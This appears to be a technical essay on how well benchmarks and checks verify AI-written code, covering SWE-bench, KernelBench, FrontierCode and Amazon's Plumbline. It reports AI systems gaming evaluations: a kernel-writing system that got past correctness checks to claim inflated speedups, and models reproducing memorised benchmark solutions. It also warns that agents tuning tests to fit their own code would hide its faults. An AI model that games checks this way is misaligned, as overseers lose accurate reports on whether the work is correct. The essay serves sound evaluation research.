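By early 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed at around 80%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

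In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show type hints in the diagrams it draws. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, so a working solution without a function of that name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, one task came from a pull request that fixed three issues in the mathematics library SymPy. The agent saw only one of the issues but had to pass the tests for all three.

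The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are one cause of failure. But even if the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't choose are all sound, the 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the 500. The research group Epoch AI estimates that only 5% to 10% of the tasks are flawed, partly because maintainers had merged the original fixes. A maintainer's decision to merge a fix is a good reason to trust the fix, but a weaker reason to trust the tests.

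OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named edit_only, which the issue didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of Django. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. An agent that writes a new training system has no published solution to reproduce, so its code may be wrong more often than its benchmark score suggests.

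OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a person making the final judgement, counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers counted 249. The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. If agents are worse at noticing what a test leaves out, that is a drawback for any system in which they approve the tests.

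### Wrong patches that pass

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so an easy improvement is to run all of a project's tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) reports that 7.8% of 877 accepted patches from three agents failed when all the tests were run.

The researchers then compared the patches with the human fixes. Their tool, PatchDiff, gives a language model both versions and prompts it to write a test that one passes and the other fails. It found such a test for 29.6% of the patches. A patch that differs from the human fix may still be correct, since the issue may not specify the behaviour being tested. Of 77 differing patches that the researchers inspected, 22 were definitely wrong, four were right, and they couldn't decide about the other 51. They estimate that about 11% of accepted patches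 are wrong, without counting any of the undecided cases as wrong.

One of the wrong patches removed a symptom without fixing its cause. SymPy could not create points with ordinary coordinates when a setting called "evaluate" was off, because a check for imaginary numbers misfired. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off. Ordinary points now worked, but SymPy also accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which it should have rejected.

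The largest recount, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), retested 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 leading agents. A language model wrote new tests for the code that each human fix affects. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches and added a test to catch each one that passed. The new suites rejected 2,184 of the accepted patches, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

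Stricter tests can also reject good patches. Yu and colleagues read the new tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the human fix. They corrected or removed these tests before the final count. They call this a false rejection rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that 10.6% is the share of tasks with bad tests, not the share of good patches that the tests reject. Yu and colleagues also assigned each of 100 rejected patches to a type of error, mostly faulty logic (47) or incomplete fixes (35), but this did not measure how often a rejection was unfair.

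Some rejections are debatable. In one Django task, 25 patches send a database password to another program without converting it to text, which fails if the password is a number. As Yu and colleagues summarise it, the issue is only a request to pass the password in a different way. It doesn't specify whether numeric passwords must work, so someone has to decide.

The estimates depend heavily on how hard the researchers looked. The table includes Yu and colleagues' scoring of UTBoost, an earlier tool that also uses a language model to write extra tests.

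| How researchers rechecked accepted patches | Patches | Rejected or judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's extra tests | 11,041 | 1.0% |
| All of the project's own tests | 877 | 7.8% |
| The project's tests, PatchDiff and manual inspection | 877 | about 11% |
| SWE-ABS, ignoring the 53 tasks that first got bad tests | 11,041 | 15.2% |
| SWE-ABS, with those tests corrected | 11,041 | 19.8% |

The top agent's results also give a rough estimate of the share of wrong programs that a check misses, which limited the quality of accepted programs in the Helmsman calculation. Under the stricter tests, this agent solved 311 of the 500 tasks and failed 189. The original tests had accepted its patches on 83 of those 189, so they missed 44% of its failures. This estimate assumes the stricter tests are always right, which isn't quite true. Still, the original tests missed a large share of the agent's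 mistakes even though developers who knew the correct fix had written them for that specific feature.

### Whether a maintainer would merge the patch

Maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, want more from a patch than correct behaviour. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models, and 265 of those patches had passed the tests. The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

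The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so a rejection in this study doesn't prove that a patch is wrong. METR therefore treats a 68% acceptance rate as a full score, which means a model with a rate of 34% scores 50%. On this scale, the scores based on maintainers' reviews were on average 24 points below the benchmark's.

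The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the issue or broke other code, but they also rejected working patches that were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The share of wrong patches is therefore probably well below half, although the maintainers couldn't run the project's automatic checks and may have missed some bugs. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

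METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those issues. That rate is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, but the samples differ. METR's was small and included failures by weaker models, which often fail because their code is wrong, while OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model kept failing.

Cognition's benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tries to automate the maintainer's decision. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, recruited more than 20 open-source developers, who spent over 40 hours on each task and wrote the criteria for a mergeable change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains the grading method, which version 2.0 largely keeps. Tests check behaviour, and for open-ended tasks a language model first adapts them to the names the agent chose,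 which avoids problems like the one with pylint's get_annotation. Other checks limit which files a patch may touch, and a language model judges design and readability. A patch scores zero if it fails any "blocker", a criterion a maintainer would insist on. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria that it meets.

Claude Opus 5.5 led at the October launch with 45.5%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison published in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A model that cleared the blockers on 60% of tasks and met 80% of the weighted criteria on those would score 48%, so Fable's score doesn't mean that 49.1% of its patches were mergeable.

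Some of the remaining patches were correct. In a task from the first version, a C++ program had to print every warning through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the other lines straight to the error output. Users would see the same text, but the patch failed a blocker because the lines could end up in different places if somebody later changed the function. Version 2.0 puts more emphasis on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs, and a patch that isn't thorough in this way is faulty. The overall score combines both kinds of failure, so it can't show how often the code was wrong.

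The human fixes also had flaws. In 80% of version 2.0 tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Reviewers often found subtle edge cases in the merged changes, and an AI agent found a security hole in one.

### Reverted changes and error counts

Evidence from a working company is more favourable to AI. He and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that developers later reverted didn't rise. This is good evidence that the extra code wasn't full of obvious faults, which should have made reverts more common. It is much weaker evidence about silent bugs, because developers don't revert a change until they notice a problem. They can also fix a fault with another change instead of reverting the first.

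Silent bugs are also missing from one of the largest studies of errors in AI-written code. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) classified 86,726 programs, written by seven language models, that failed to compile or had errors when they ran. They excluded programs with wrong outputs because recognising those requires working out what the program was supposed to do. That limit is sensible for a study of error messages, but it excludes the failures that matter most here. In *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2026) reviewed 126 studies and found functional bugs among the most frequently reported kinds. But how often researchers report a kind of bug is only a loose guide to how often agents produce it.

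### When the agent writes its own tests

The tests in SWE-bench come from people who knew the right fix. An agent that writes a new system often has to write the tests too, so the same misunderstanding can affect both the code and the tests. For example, suppose a hospital with 900 records sends back 0.2 and a clinic with 100 records sends back 0.8. If the agent mistakenly thinks that a federated average ignores record counts, it will write code that returns 0.5 and a test that expects 0.5.

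The same thing can happen without any misunderstanding. When a generated test fails, either the code or the test may be wrong. PatchDiff treats the human fix as correct and has the language model change the test's expected results until the test passes on the code with that fix. This is reasonable because the human fix is probably right. An agent that adjusted tests to match its own unverified code would copy the code's faults into the tests.

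Even tests based on correct code can be poor at finding faults in other versions of that code. For 133 of the accepted patches, Wang and colleagues used two general test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, to write tests from the code with the human fix. None of these tests revealed a difference in the agents' patches, whereas PatchDiff, which uses both the human fix and the agent's patch, revealed differences in 56. The comparison is somewhat unfair because technical problems left Pynguin with tests for only three patches, but CoverUp produced tests for 40.

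Tests aimed at likely mistakes seem to work better than tests aimed at covering more code. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the initial generated tests rejected at least one accepted patch on 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines of code that the initial tests had missed raised the number only to 198, while adding tests against deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. An agent could use the same method on its own work by injecting bugs into its code and checking that its tests fail, but it would still miss mistakes that it doesn't recognise as mistakes.

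FrontierCode requires agents' tests to fail on the unfixed code. This catches tests that pass whatever the code does, but a test can fail on the unfixed code and still accept a wrong fix. The check also can't be applied to a newly written program, which has no earlier broken version.

Another option is property-based testing, in which a tool generates many inputs and checks that a general rule holds for each, so nobody has to work out each answer. One rule for a weighted average is that splitting a client into two, each with half the records and the same weights, must not change the result. If the hospital becomes two clients with 450 records each, the correct average stays at 0.26. With the averaging bug, the result changes from 0.5 to 0.4, and the test fails.

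Tests of other properties would miss the bug. The faulty program's average still lies between the lowest and highest client values, as it must, and still doesn't depend on the order of the clients. An agent that doesn't realise record counts matter would have little reason to think of the splitting test. A separate tester who works from the user's request, without seeing the code, is more likely to think of it, especially if the tester is a person or a different language model.

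## KernelBench: GPU code tested against a reference on random inputs

A GPU kernel is a small, low-level program that runs in parallel on a graphics processor and carries out one step of a model's computation, such as multiplying two matrices. PyTorch already has working code for most of these steps. People ask agents for new kernels because they want faster ones or have a new chip that PyTorch doesn't support yet. A tester can use the existing code as a reference implementation and compare its outputs with the new kernel's on as many inputs as they like, without having to work out the expected results themselves.

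### How KernelBench judges a kernel

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) collects 250 tasks of this kind, ranging from single operations to complete models. In each task, a language model receives a PyTorch program and must write a faster replacement. The benchmark runs both programs on five sets of random inputs and compares the outputs. The numbers differ between sets, but the shapes of the inputs, such as how many rows and columns a matrix has, stay the same.

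The outputs don't have to match exactly, since a fast kernel may add numbers in a different order. According to Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, the original check accepted an output if each number in it satisfied

|kernel − reference| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 · |reference|

If the reference gives 2, a kernel passes with any result from 1.97 to 2.03. If the reference gives 0.001, even a result ten times too large passes. METR removed 45 of the 250 tasks before using the benchmark (*Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, 2025). In some of the removed tasks, every correct output was between −0.01 and 0.01. In others, the output hardly depended on the input.

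Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains the benchmark, has since repaired many of these tasks and changed the input sizes to make the timing more reliable (*KernelBench v0.1*). The lab also added a function that draws inputs from other distributions, but the tasks still use normally distributed numbers by default.

The tolerance is now 0.0001 for standard 32-bit numbers and still 0.01 for 16-bit ones. Even the stricter value is too loose for some tasks. One *KernelBench* task computes softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities. The list is so long that the largest correct output is about 0.000004, according to *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026).

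### What five random inputs can show

Suppose a kernel gives a wrong result on a share p of random inputs. It passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate of a kernel that has passed all n tests:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is about 3/n.

| Random inputs, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
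|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

So five inputs can't rule out a kernel that fails almost half the time, though in practice they do better than that. Ouyang and colleagues tested 100 generated kernels on five inputs and then on 100. Fifty kernels passed every time, 19 gave wrong values every time, and the other 31 didn't compile, crashed or returned an output of the wrong shape. No kernel was right on some inputs and wrong on others, probably because each input contains so many numbers that a wrong formula nearly always spoils some of them. With 50 kernels passing, the same formula gives an upper limit of 5.8% on the share of kernels that pass on five inputs but could fail on at least one of the extra 95.

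But the bound covers only inputs drawn in the same way, which matters more than the number of inputs. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) describes a softmax kernel that works only for some row lengths. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. A GPU processes rows in blocks of a fixed size, so a row that doesn't fill its block needs padding. The padding should be −∞, because e^(−∞) is 0 and adds nothing to the total. This kernel used 0, and since e^0 is 1, each padded position adds 1 to the total. For three scores of 0 in a block of four, the kernel gives 1/4 for each score instead of 1/3.

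A row of 256 scores needs no padding, so a million random rows of that length would all pass, and the bound would fall to 0.0003%. The kernel would still be wrong for rows of three scores. In Sarkar's experiment, the kernel failed none of the ten tests with regular sizes and six of the ten with irregular sizes.

The averaging bug would likewise survive any number of random weights if every test client had the same number of records.

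Sarkar planted the softmax bug and eight others in working kernels, and reports that all nine passed a fixed-shape check. Tests with varied shapes and number formats caught all nine and flagged none of 15 correct kernels. The first result may exaggerate KernelBench's weakness, because one of the bugs doubles every output of a common function, which a tolerance of 0.01 should normally catch.

### Stricter tests of accepted kernels

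Shah and Shrestha took 2,638 kernels written by language models from a public collection. All had a recorded speedup, which they treat as a sign that the collection's own checks had accepted them. KernelBench's original check passed 93.7% of these kernels. The researchers then tried other shapes, extreme values, different number formats, repeated runs, and inputs containing NaN or infinity.

| Result | Share of the 2,638 kernels |
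|---|---|
| Failed at least one test | 62.1% |
| The same, without the test for NaN and infinity | 42.9% |
| Failed in a way that no tolerance could excuse | 39.5% |
| The same, without the test for NaN and infinity | 8.7% |

KernelBench's check passed 1,487 kernels that failed the stricter tests and rejected only 14 that passed them. Tightening KernelBench's tolerance to 0.0001 reduced the 1,487 to 1,263.

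Much depends on whether the test for NaN and infinity is fair. The kernels that failed it returned ordinary numbers for inputs containing these values, where PyTorch would have propagated them. A user whose inputs are always finite would never notice. In training, however, NaN is often the first visible sign of a bug, and a kernel that replaces it with an ordinary number hides the bug. Shah and Shrestha count this as a fault because each kernel is supposed to be a drop-in replacement for a PyTorch program. That standard seems right for code that an agent will use in training.

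Of the kernels to which the shape test applied, 18.1% failed. But KernelBench gives the model the exact input shapes, and writing for one shape is a legitimate way to gain speed. Such a kernel is correct for its task but becomes a bug when someone reuses it on shapes it can't handle. Its approval should therefore list the shapes the tester tried.

The precision failures are harder to defend. Of the kernels that the researchers could test for them, 13.8% kept a running total in 16-bit numbers where the reference used 32-bit numbers. In the common fp16 format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so a kernel that adds up 10,000 ones this way gets stuck at 2,048, though it would sum a short row correctly.

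Shah and Shrestha traced 31 disputed kernels by hand. They judged 16 to be clearly broken, eight to be wrong only under a stricter tolerance, and seven to be outside the scope of the strict count, so the 62.1% is better read as an upper estimate. The rate also varies between collections. Of 213 kernels from an archive published by the Japanese company Sakana AI, 37 failed at other shapes, but only one gave wrong values when the researchers varied the inputs at the original shape.

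Newer models do well when only the input values change. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) kept KernelBench's input shapes and ran each kernel on the original inputs and on those inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. The extra tests affected 11.6% of the problems. Given five attempts at each problem, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still produced at least one kernel that passed on all four sets of inputs for 96% to 99% of problems, depending on the difficulty level.

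None of these rates covers the backward pass, the part of training that computes gradients. KernelBench tests only the forward pass, which computes the model's output. Shah and Shrestha had a gradient test ready, but the kernels in their collection had no backward pass to test. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that covers both passes and several input settings. A tester can also check gradients without a reference, by changing one input slightly and comparing the change in the output with the change calculated from the gradient. No one yet knows how often accepted kernels would fail such tests.

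### Kernels that exploit the evaluation

Some generated kernels scored well by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced that its system could write kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels and found them bogus. In a correction reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company confirmed that its system had avoided the correctness check in some cases, and apologised. Lange and colleagues at Sakana AI later found that their system's average speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49 when they excluded the flawed KernelBench tasks.

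The way people search for fast kernels makes this problem worse. METR's agent made up to 300 attempts per task and kept the best kernel that passed. Skipping part of the work makes a program faster, so choosing the fastest program that passes favours faults that the check misses. In Helmsman's repair loop, a wrong program only had to pass the checks, but here it may also be chosen over correct programs because it is faster.

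Lange and colleagues also had language models read the kernels for errors before testing them. On a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect kernels, the model checking for numerical errors was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers sensibly used these models only to choose which kernels to test first. KernelBench's maintainers leave the final judgement to users. In the project's readme, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *KernelBench*, they state that they don't validate individual kernels or reported results.

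### TritorX: passing every test for an operator

*Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes TritorX, a system at Meta that writes kernels for the company's own AI chips. A new chip needs its own versions of hundreds of PyTorch operators, the basic functions people use to build models. TritorX prioritizes covering as many of these operators as possible over speed.

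For each operator, a language model writes a kernel from the documentation and a few worked examples. TritorX runs the kernel on the chip and compares its output with that of PyTorch's ordinary CPU version. If the outputs don't match, the model receives a summary of both and tries again, for up to three sessions of 15 calls each.

The test inputs come mainly from OpInfo, a collection that PyTorch's own developers use. They vary in shape, number format and options, and some operators have hundreds of tests. In TritorX, an operator counts as covered only if a kernel passes all of its tests. TritorX covered 481 of 568 operators (84.7%), with more than 20,000 tests in total, or roughly 40 per operator.

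This standard is much more demanding than five random inputs at one shape. The zero-failure bound doesn't apply to it, because people chose the tests. Forty tests of awkward cases may reveal more than 40 random inputs would, but they reveal nothing about a case nobody thought of. When Hammond and colleagues added inputs from models in production, they found gaps OpInfo had missed. TritorX can use such inputs to repair a kernel, but then they are no longer an independent check on it.

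The set of 568 operators also excludes some difficult ones. Hammond and colleagues left out operators that produce random numbers, because the chip and the CPU generate them differently and the outputs needn't match. For practical reasons, they left out operators with 900 or more tests too.

### Freivalds' check

Random testing can give a far stronger guarantee when the problem has the right mathematical structure. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check whether a matrix C is the product of A and B. The checker picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is correct, the two are equal in exact arithmetic. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, one comparison takes about 50 million multiplications, while computing the product in the standard way takes 69 billion.

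Suppose one entry of C, in column j, is wrong by d. In that entry's row, changing r_j from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results by d, so the gap can't be zero for both choices, whatever the rest of r is. A wrong product therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and k independent rounds with probability at most 2^(−k). After 20 rounds, that probability is less than one in a million.

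KernelBench's five inputs give no such guarantee, because a kernel's errors may occur only on inputs that the test never draws. Freivalds' guarantee holds for every pair of matrices and every kind of error, provided the checker picks r after the kernel has finished. But it covers only the product just checked, so the kernel needs another check for each new pair of matrices.

Rounding weakens the guarantee. It makes A(Br) and Cr differ slightly even when the kernel is right, so the checker has to accept gaps up to some tolerance t. The two choices of r_j give gaps that are d apart, and both can lie between −t and t if d is no larger than 2t. The 2^(−k) guarantee therefore covers only errors larger than 2t. The tolerance also has to grow with the matrices, because each number in Cr is a sum of thousands of rounded numbers, and it has to be especially large for 16-bit kernels.

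Nobody knows a comparable check for a whole training algorithm. Freivalds' method works because multiplying by a matrix is a linear operation, so A(Br) gives the same answer as (AB)r with less computation. Training is a long chain of nonlinear steps, each starting from the weights the last one produced, and there is no known shortcut from the data to the final weights. A tester could check every matrix product in a training run, but this would miss errors in what the program chooses to compute. The averaging bug, for example, involves no arithmetic error. Cryptographic methods can prove that a computer followed a given program, but not that it was the right program. For whole runs, the practical option is to compare them with a trusted reference run.

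### When the reference is wrong

Comparison also depends on the reference being right. The PyTorch documentation gives an example in which it isn't. A vector with two entries of 10^20 has length 1.4 × 10^20, which is within the range of a 32-bit floating-point number. PyTorch's function for computing the length returns infinity, because the squares of the entries are too large for that format. A kernel that avoided this problem would give a better answer and fail the comparison.

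Testers often look for library bugs by running the same function on a CPU and a GPU and comparing the results. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a different method, TransFuzz. It takes an old bug report, finds functions that do similar work, and has a language model write a test for the same kind of mistake, including a rule for recognising a wrong result. TransFuzz found 31 new silent bugs in PyTorch, 74% of which had been in the library for more than three years. Comparing CPU and GPU results would have missed 30 of the 31.

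The comparison misses a bug when both versions make the same mistake. In one of the older bug reports, functions unexpectedly changed PyTorch's global settings, such as whether it records gradients, on both the CPU and the GPU. The 96% probably overstates the method's general weakness, though. Testers had already used CPU–GPU comparison for years, so many of the bugs it can find were presumably gone.

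Such bugs cause problems for systems like TritorX, which use the CPU version as the reference. If that version contradicts its own documentation, an agent that follows the documentation will fail the test, and the repair loop will then push the agent to copy the bug.

Correct code can also give wrong results after an agent has finished writing it, because PyTorch's compiler, which rewrites models to run faster, has bugs. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, studied 116 confirmed cases in which a compiled model gave wrong outputs without warning. Such bugs made up 19.2% of the 296 high-priority PyTorch bug reports from the year to April 2025. One such bug prevented OLMo, an open language model, from converging during training.

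Five existing testing tools together caught only 33.8% of the compiler bugs in the researchers' benchmark. The researchers then had a language model modify existing tests to recreate the conditions behind earlier bugs. This exposed 23 new bugs, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed. Because of such bugs, an agent's program can pass every test before compilation and still train wrongly afterwards. Also testing the compiled version against the uncompiled one would catch some of these faults.

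## Plumbline and ForgeTrain: training code compared with a trusted reference

Unlike a kernel, a complete training run usually has no trusted result to compare it with. Plumbline, Amazon's validation system for language-model training, therefore splits the run into parts and finds a reference for each. Wen and colleagues mainly use it when a training framework has just added support for a newly released model. Teams then want to train the model further on their own data, but few people have tried the new code.

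Their main rule is that no reference may come from the code under test. Some references are files published with the model, such as its weights and its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, the word fragments the model reads. Others are independent calculations of the same quantity. A run's saved state also counts as a reference. This stretches the rule slightly, because the framework produced that state, but the check only tests whether saving and reloading preserve it.

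### Parts with one right answer

Outside the gradient computation, most parts of a run have exactly one correct output, so Plumbline can usually compare them without a tolerance.

The data check runs every example in its test datasets through the framework's own pipeline. It compares the resulting tokens and labels with those from the official tokenizer and chat template, the model's fixed format for conversations. The labels show which tokens the model should learn to produce. For the model GLM-5.3-Flash, the labels left out the token that ends a reply, so the model got no training in when to stop, even though the loss on the other tokens fell as usual.

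Plumbline fills the whole model with NaN before loading the released weights. Any weight that the loading code skips stays NaN, whereas it might otherwise hold a plausible random value. Plumbline also compares the loaded weights with the official file.

The save-and-resume check compares each GPU's training state just after a save with its state after a restarted run has loaded that save. The two must match bit for bit, including counters such as the optimizer's step number. In one setup for GLM-5.3-Flash, the restarted run didn't restore that number. Its loss differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02%.

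Exporting a trained model is awkward to test because nobody knows in advance which weights the exported file should contain. Plumbline trains for one step with a learning rate of zero, which leaves the weights unchanged, so the exported weights must match the originals exactly. It then loads the export into the software that answers users' requests and checks that the exported model behaves like the original.

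The optimizer-step check takes the framework's predictions and gradients and recalculates, at high precision, the loss and update they should produce. This covers a bug similar to the averaging bug, in which a program averages the GPUs' losses without accounting for how many tokens each GPU processed. Because rounding requires a small tolerance, Plumbline also injects a fault into a copy of the data each time it runs this check, and the check passes only if it catches that fault.

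### How much two gradients may differ

Gradients are harder to compare, because rounding makes them differ slightly between correct programs. Plumbline runs one training step in the framework and compares it with the same step in the model's published code, which for these models is in Hugging Face's library. To reduce computation, it runs only the model's first layers, with their real weights, and includes enough of them to cover every type of layer. The reference runs on a CPU in 32-bit arithmetic and processes each document separately. It therefore shares none of the framework's GPU kernels or methods of dividing work between GPUs.

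For each group of weights that belong to one component of the model, Plumbline calculates a relative error:

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

Here g is the framework's gradient, g_ref is the reference gradient, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If g_ref is (3, 4) and g is (3.03, 3.96), the difference is (0.03, −0.04), which has length 0.05. The length of g_ref is 5, so s = 0.05 / 5 = 0.01.

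Whether 0.01 is too much depends on the noise, which Plumbline measures in two ways. F₁ is the value of s between two runs of the unchanged training recipe. F₂ is the value of s between the reference in 16-bit arithmetic and the reference in 32-bit arithmetic. The group fails when

s > 4 · max(F₁, F₂)

With noise floors of 0.002 and 0.004, the limit is 0.016 and the example passes.

Plumbline repeats this test with one setting changed at a time, and with both short and long texts, because a new type of layer may run different code in each case. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, some weights received eight times the correct gradient when the framework split layers across eight GPUs. The framework had already summed the gradient across the GPUs, so each GPU held the total, and then it added up the eight totals.

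Measured alone, those weights would have a relative error of 7. But Plumbline checks the whole group at once, so it can miss a fault in a small part of the group. If the affected weights contributed only a thousandth of the group's gradient length, s would be 0.007, and the fault would pass whenever the larger noise floor was 0.002.

Wen and colleagues examined how well the factor of four separates good code from bad, using three models on three frameworks. In runs without a known defect, the error was at most 3.44 times the larger noise floor. In steps that had a known defect and failed the test, it was at least 4.35 times the floor. This gap is narrow, and the second figure had to be above four times the floor because it covers only steps that failed. The figures don't show how many defects produce errors of two or three times the floor and pass.

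### Sixty-one problems in two months

In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues ran the full set of checks on 13 combinations of five models and three frameworks. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. A cause that affected two frameworks counts as two problems.

| What went wrong | Problems | Of these, silent |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or loss masks differed from the official release | 12 | 11 |
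| Layers broke when the framework split them across GPUs, packed documents together or used another kernel | 14 | 6 |
| Training failed at particular text lengths | 9 | 1 |
| The program lost or misapplied optimizer updates | 7 | 4 |
| A resumed run started from the wrong state | 5 | 5 |
| Converting the model between file formats altered it | 10 | 5 |
| Jobs on several machines hung or didn't start | 4 | 0 |

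The checks that compare one part of training with a reference were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems, and an agent reading the framework's code found two more. Plumbline also has convergence checks, which train for 100 steps on each of three datasets and test whether the run followed its recipe and stayed stable. These were the first to find only one of the silent problems, but 20 of the 29 problems that caused visible trouble.

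The reference checks came first partly because many of them need no training and so run early. Stronger evidence is that at least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that later passed their convergence checks. The convergence checks resemble Helmsman's log heuristics but apply fixed rules to longer runs, and they still missed at least half of the silent problems.

The 61 problems don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many others were present. A trial with injected bugs, like the one Gwardys ran, would help to estimate one. Most of the problems seem to have been real defects in public software, though. Its developers have fixed or received reports of 42 of them, and Wen and colleagues were the first to report eight.

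### Transposed experts and vanishing updates

The most dramatic silent fault was in the code that loaded the compressed weights of gpt-oss-20b, an open mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI. The code transposed a matrix in each of the model's 32 experts, swapping rows and columns. A transposed matrix usually has the wrong shape and causes a crash, but these were square. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 7), while its transpose turns it into (4, 6). Both outputs have the same shape, so checking the shape would not catch the error.

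Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right token, so a loss of 1.48 corresponds to a typical probability of 23%, and 17.08 to about one in 26 million. Guessing at random from a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens would give a loss of only 12.2. The loss still fell during training, and the run passed its convergence checks because they test whether training is stable, not how high the loss is. The agent noticed the fault while reading the conversion code, and the gradient test confirmed it.

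A simple rule about the starting loss would have caught this fault, but not the next one, in which the loss looked normal throughout. To save memory, the program stored its weights only in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps about two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, adjacent bf16 numbers are 0.00012 apart. The learning rate was 0.000005, and the optimizer, AdamW, typically moves a weight by about that much per step. Adding 0.000005 to a weight of 0.02 and rounding to the nearest bf16 number leaves the weight unchanged.

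The weight gets stuck, like the 16-bit running totals in some generated kernels. After 1,000 steps in one direction, it should have moved by 0.005, a quarter of its value, but it hasn't moved. At this learning rate, only weights smaller than about 0.002 can change. Wen and colleagues sampled weights that a step should have changed and found that 92% kept their old value. Programs normally avoid this by having the optimizer update a 32-bit copy of the weights.

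### Fixed rules, with a person to confirm each finding

A coding agent runs Plumbline but can't influence what counts as a pass. The rules are fixed in each version of the system, and the agent only chooses which settings to test and in what order. A check that can't complete its comparison returns "inconclusive" or "not evaluated", never a pass. When a check fails, the agent looks for the cause, a second agent reconstructs the finding from the raw records, and a human reviewer confirms it.

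This is much better than Helmsman's approach, which leaves the verdict to a language model. However, the human reviewer confirms only reported problems. If the agent leaves an important setting out of its plan, the reviewer has to notice the omission when approving the plan, because no failed check will reveal it. Wen and colleagues also want to automate more of the reviewer's work.

The approach depends on having references, and for the newest models there may be none. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no Hugging Face version when Wen and colleagues tested it, so Plumbline couldn't verify its layers. DeepSeek's own code for running the model might serve as a reference, but it covers only the forward pass. Plumbline can also compare one setting of the framework with another, but it records the result without a verdict because both settings share the new code and may share its bugs. An agent that invents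 a new architecture or training method would also have no reference for it. Plumbline could still check the agent's data, saved states and optimizer updates, but not the new part.

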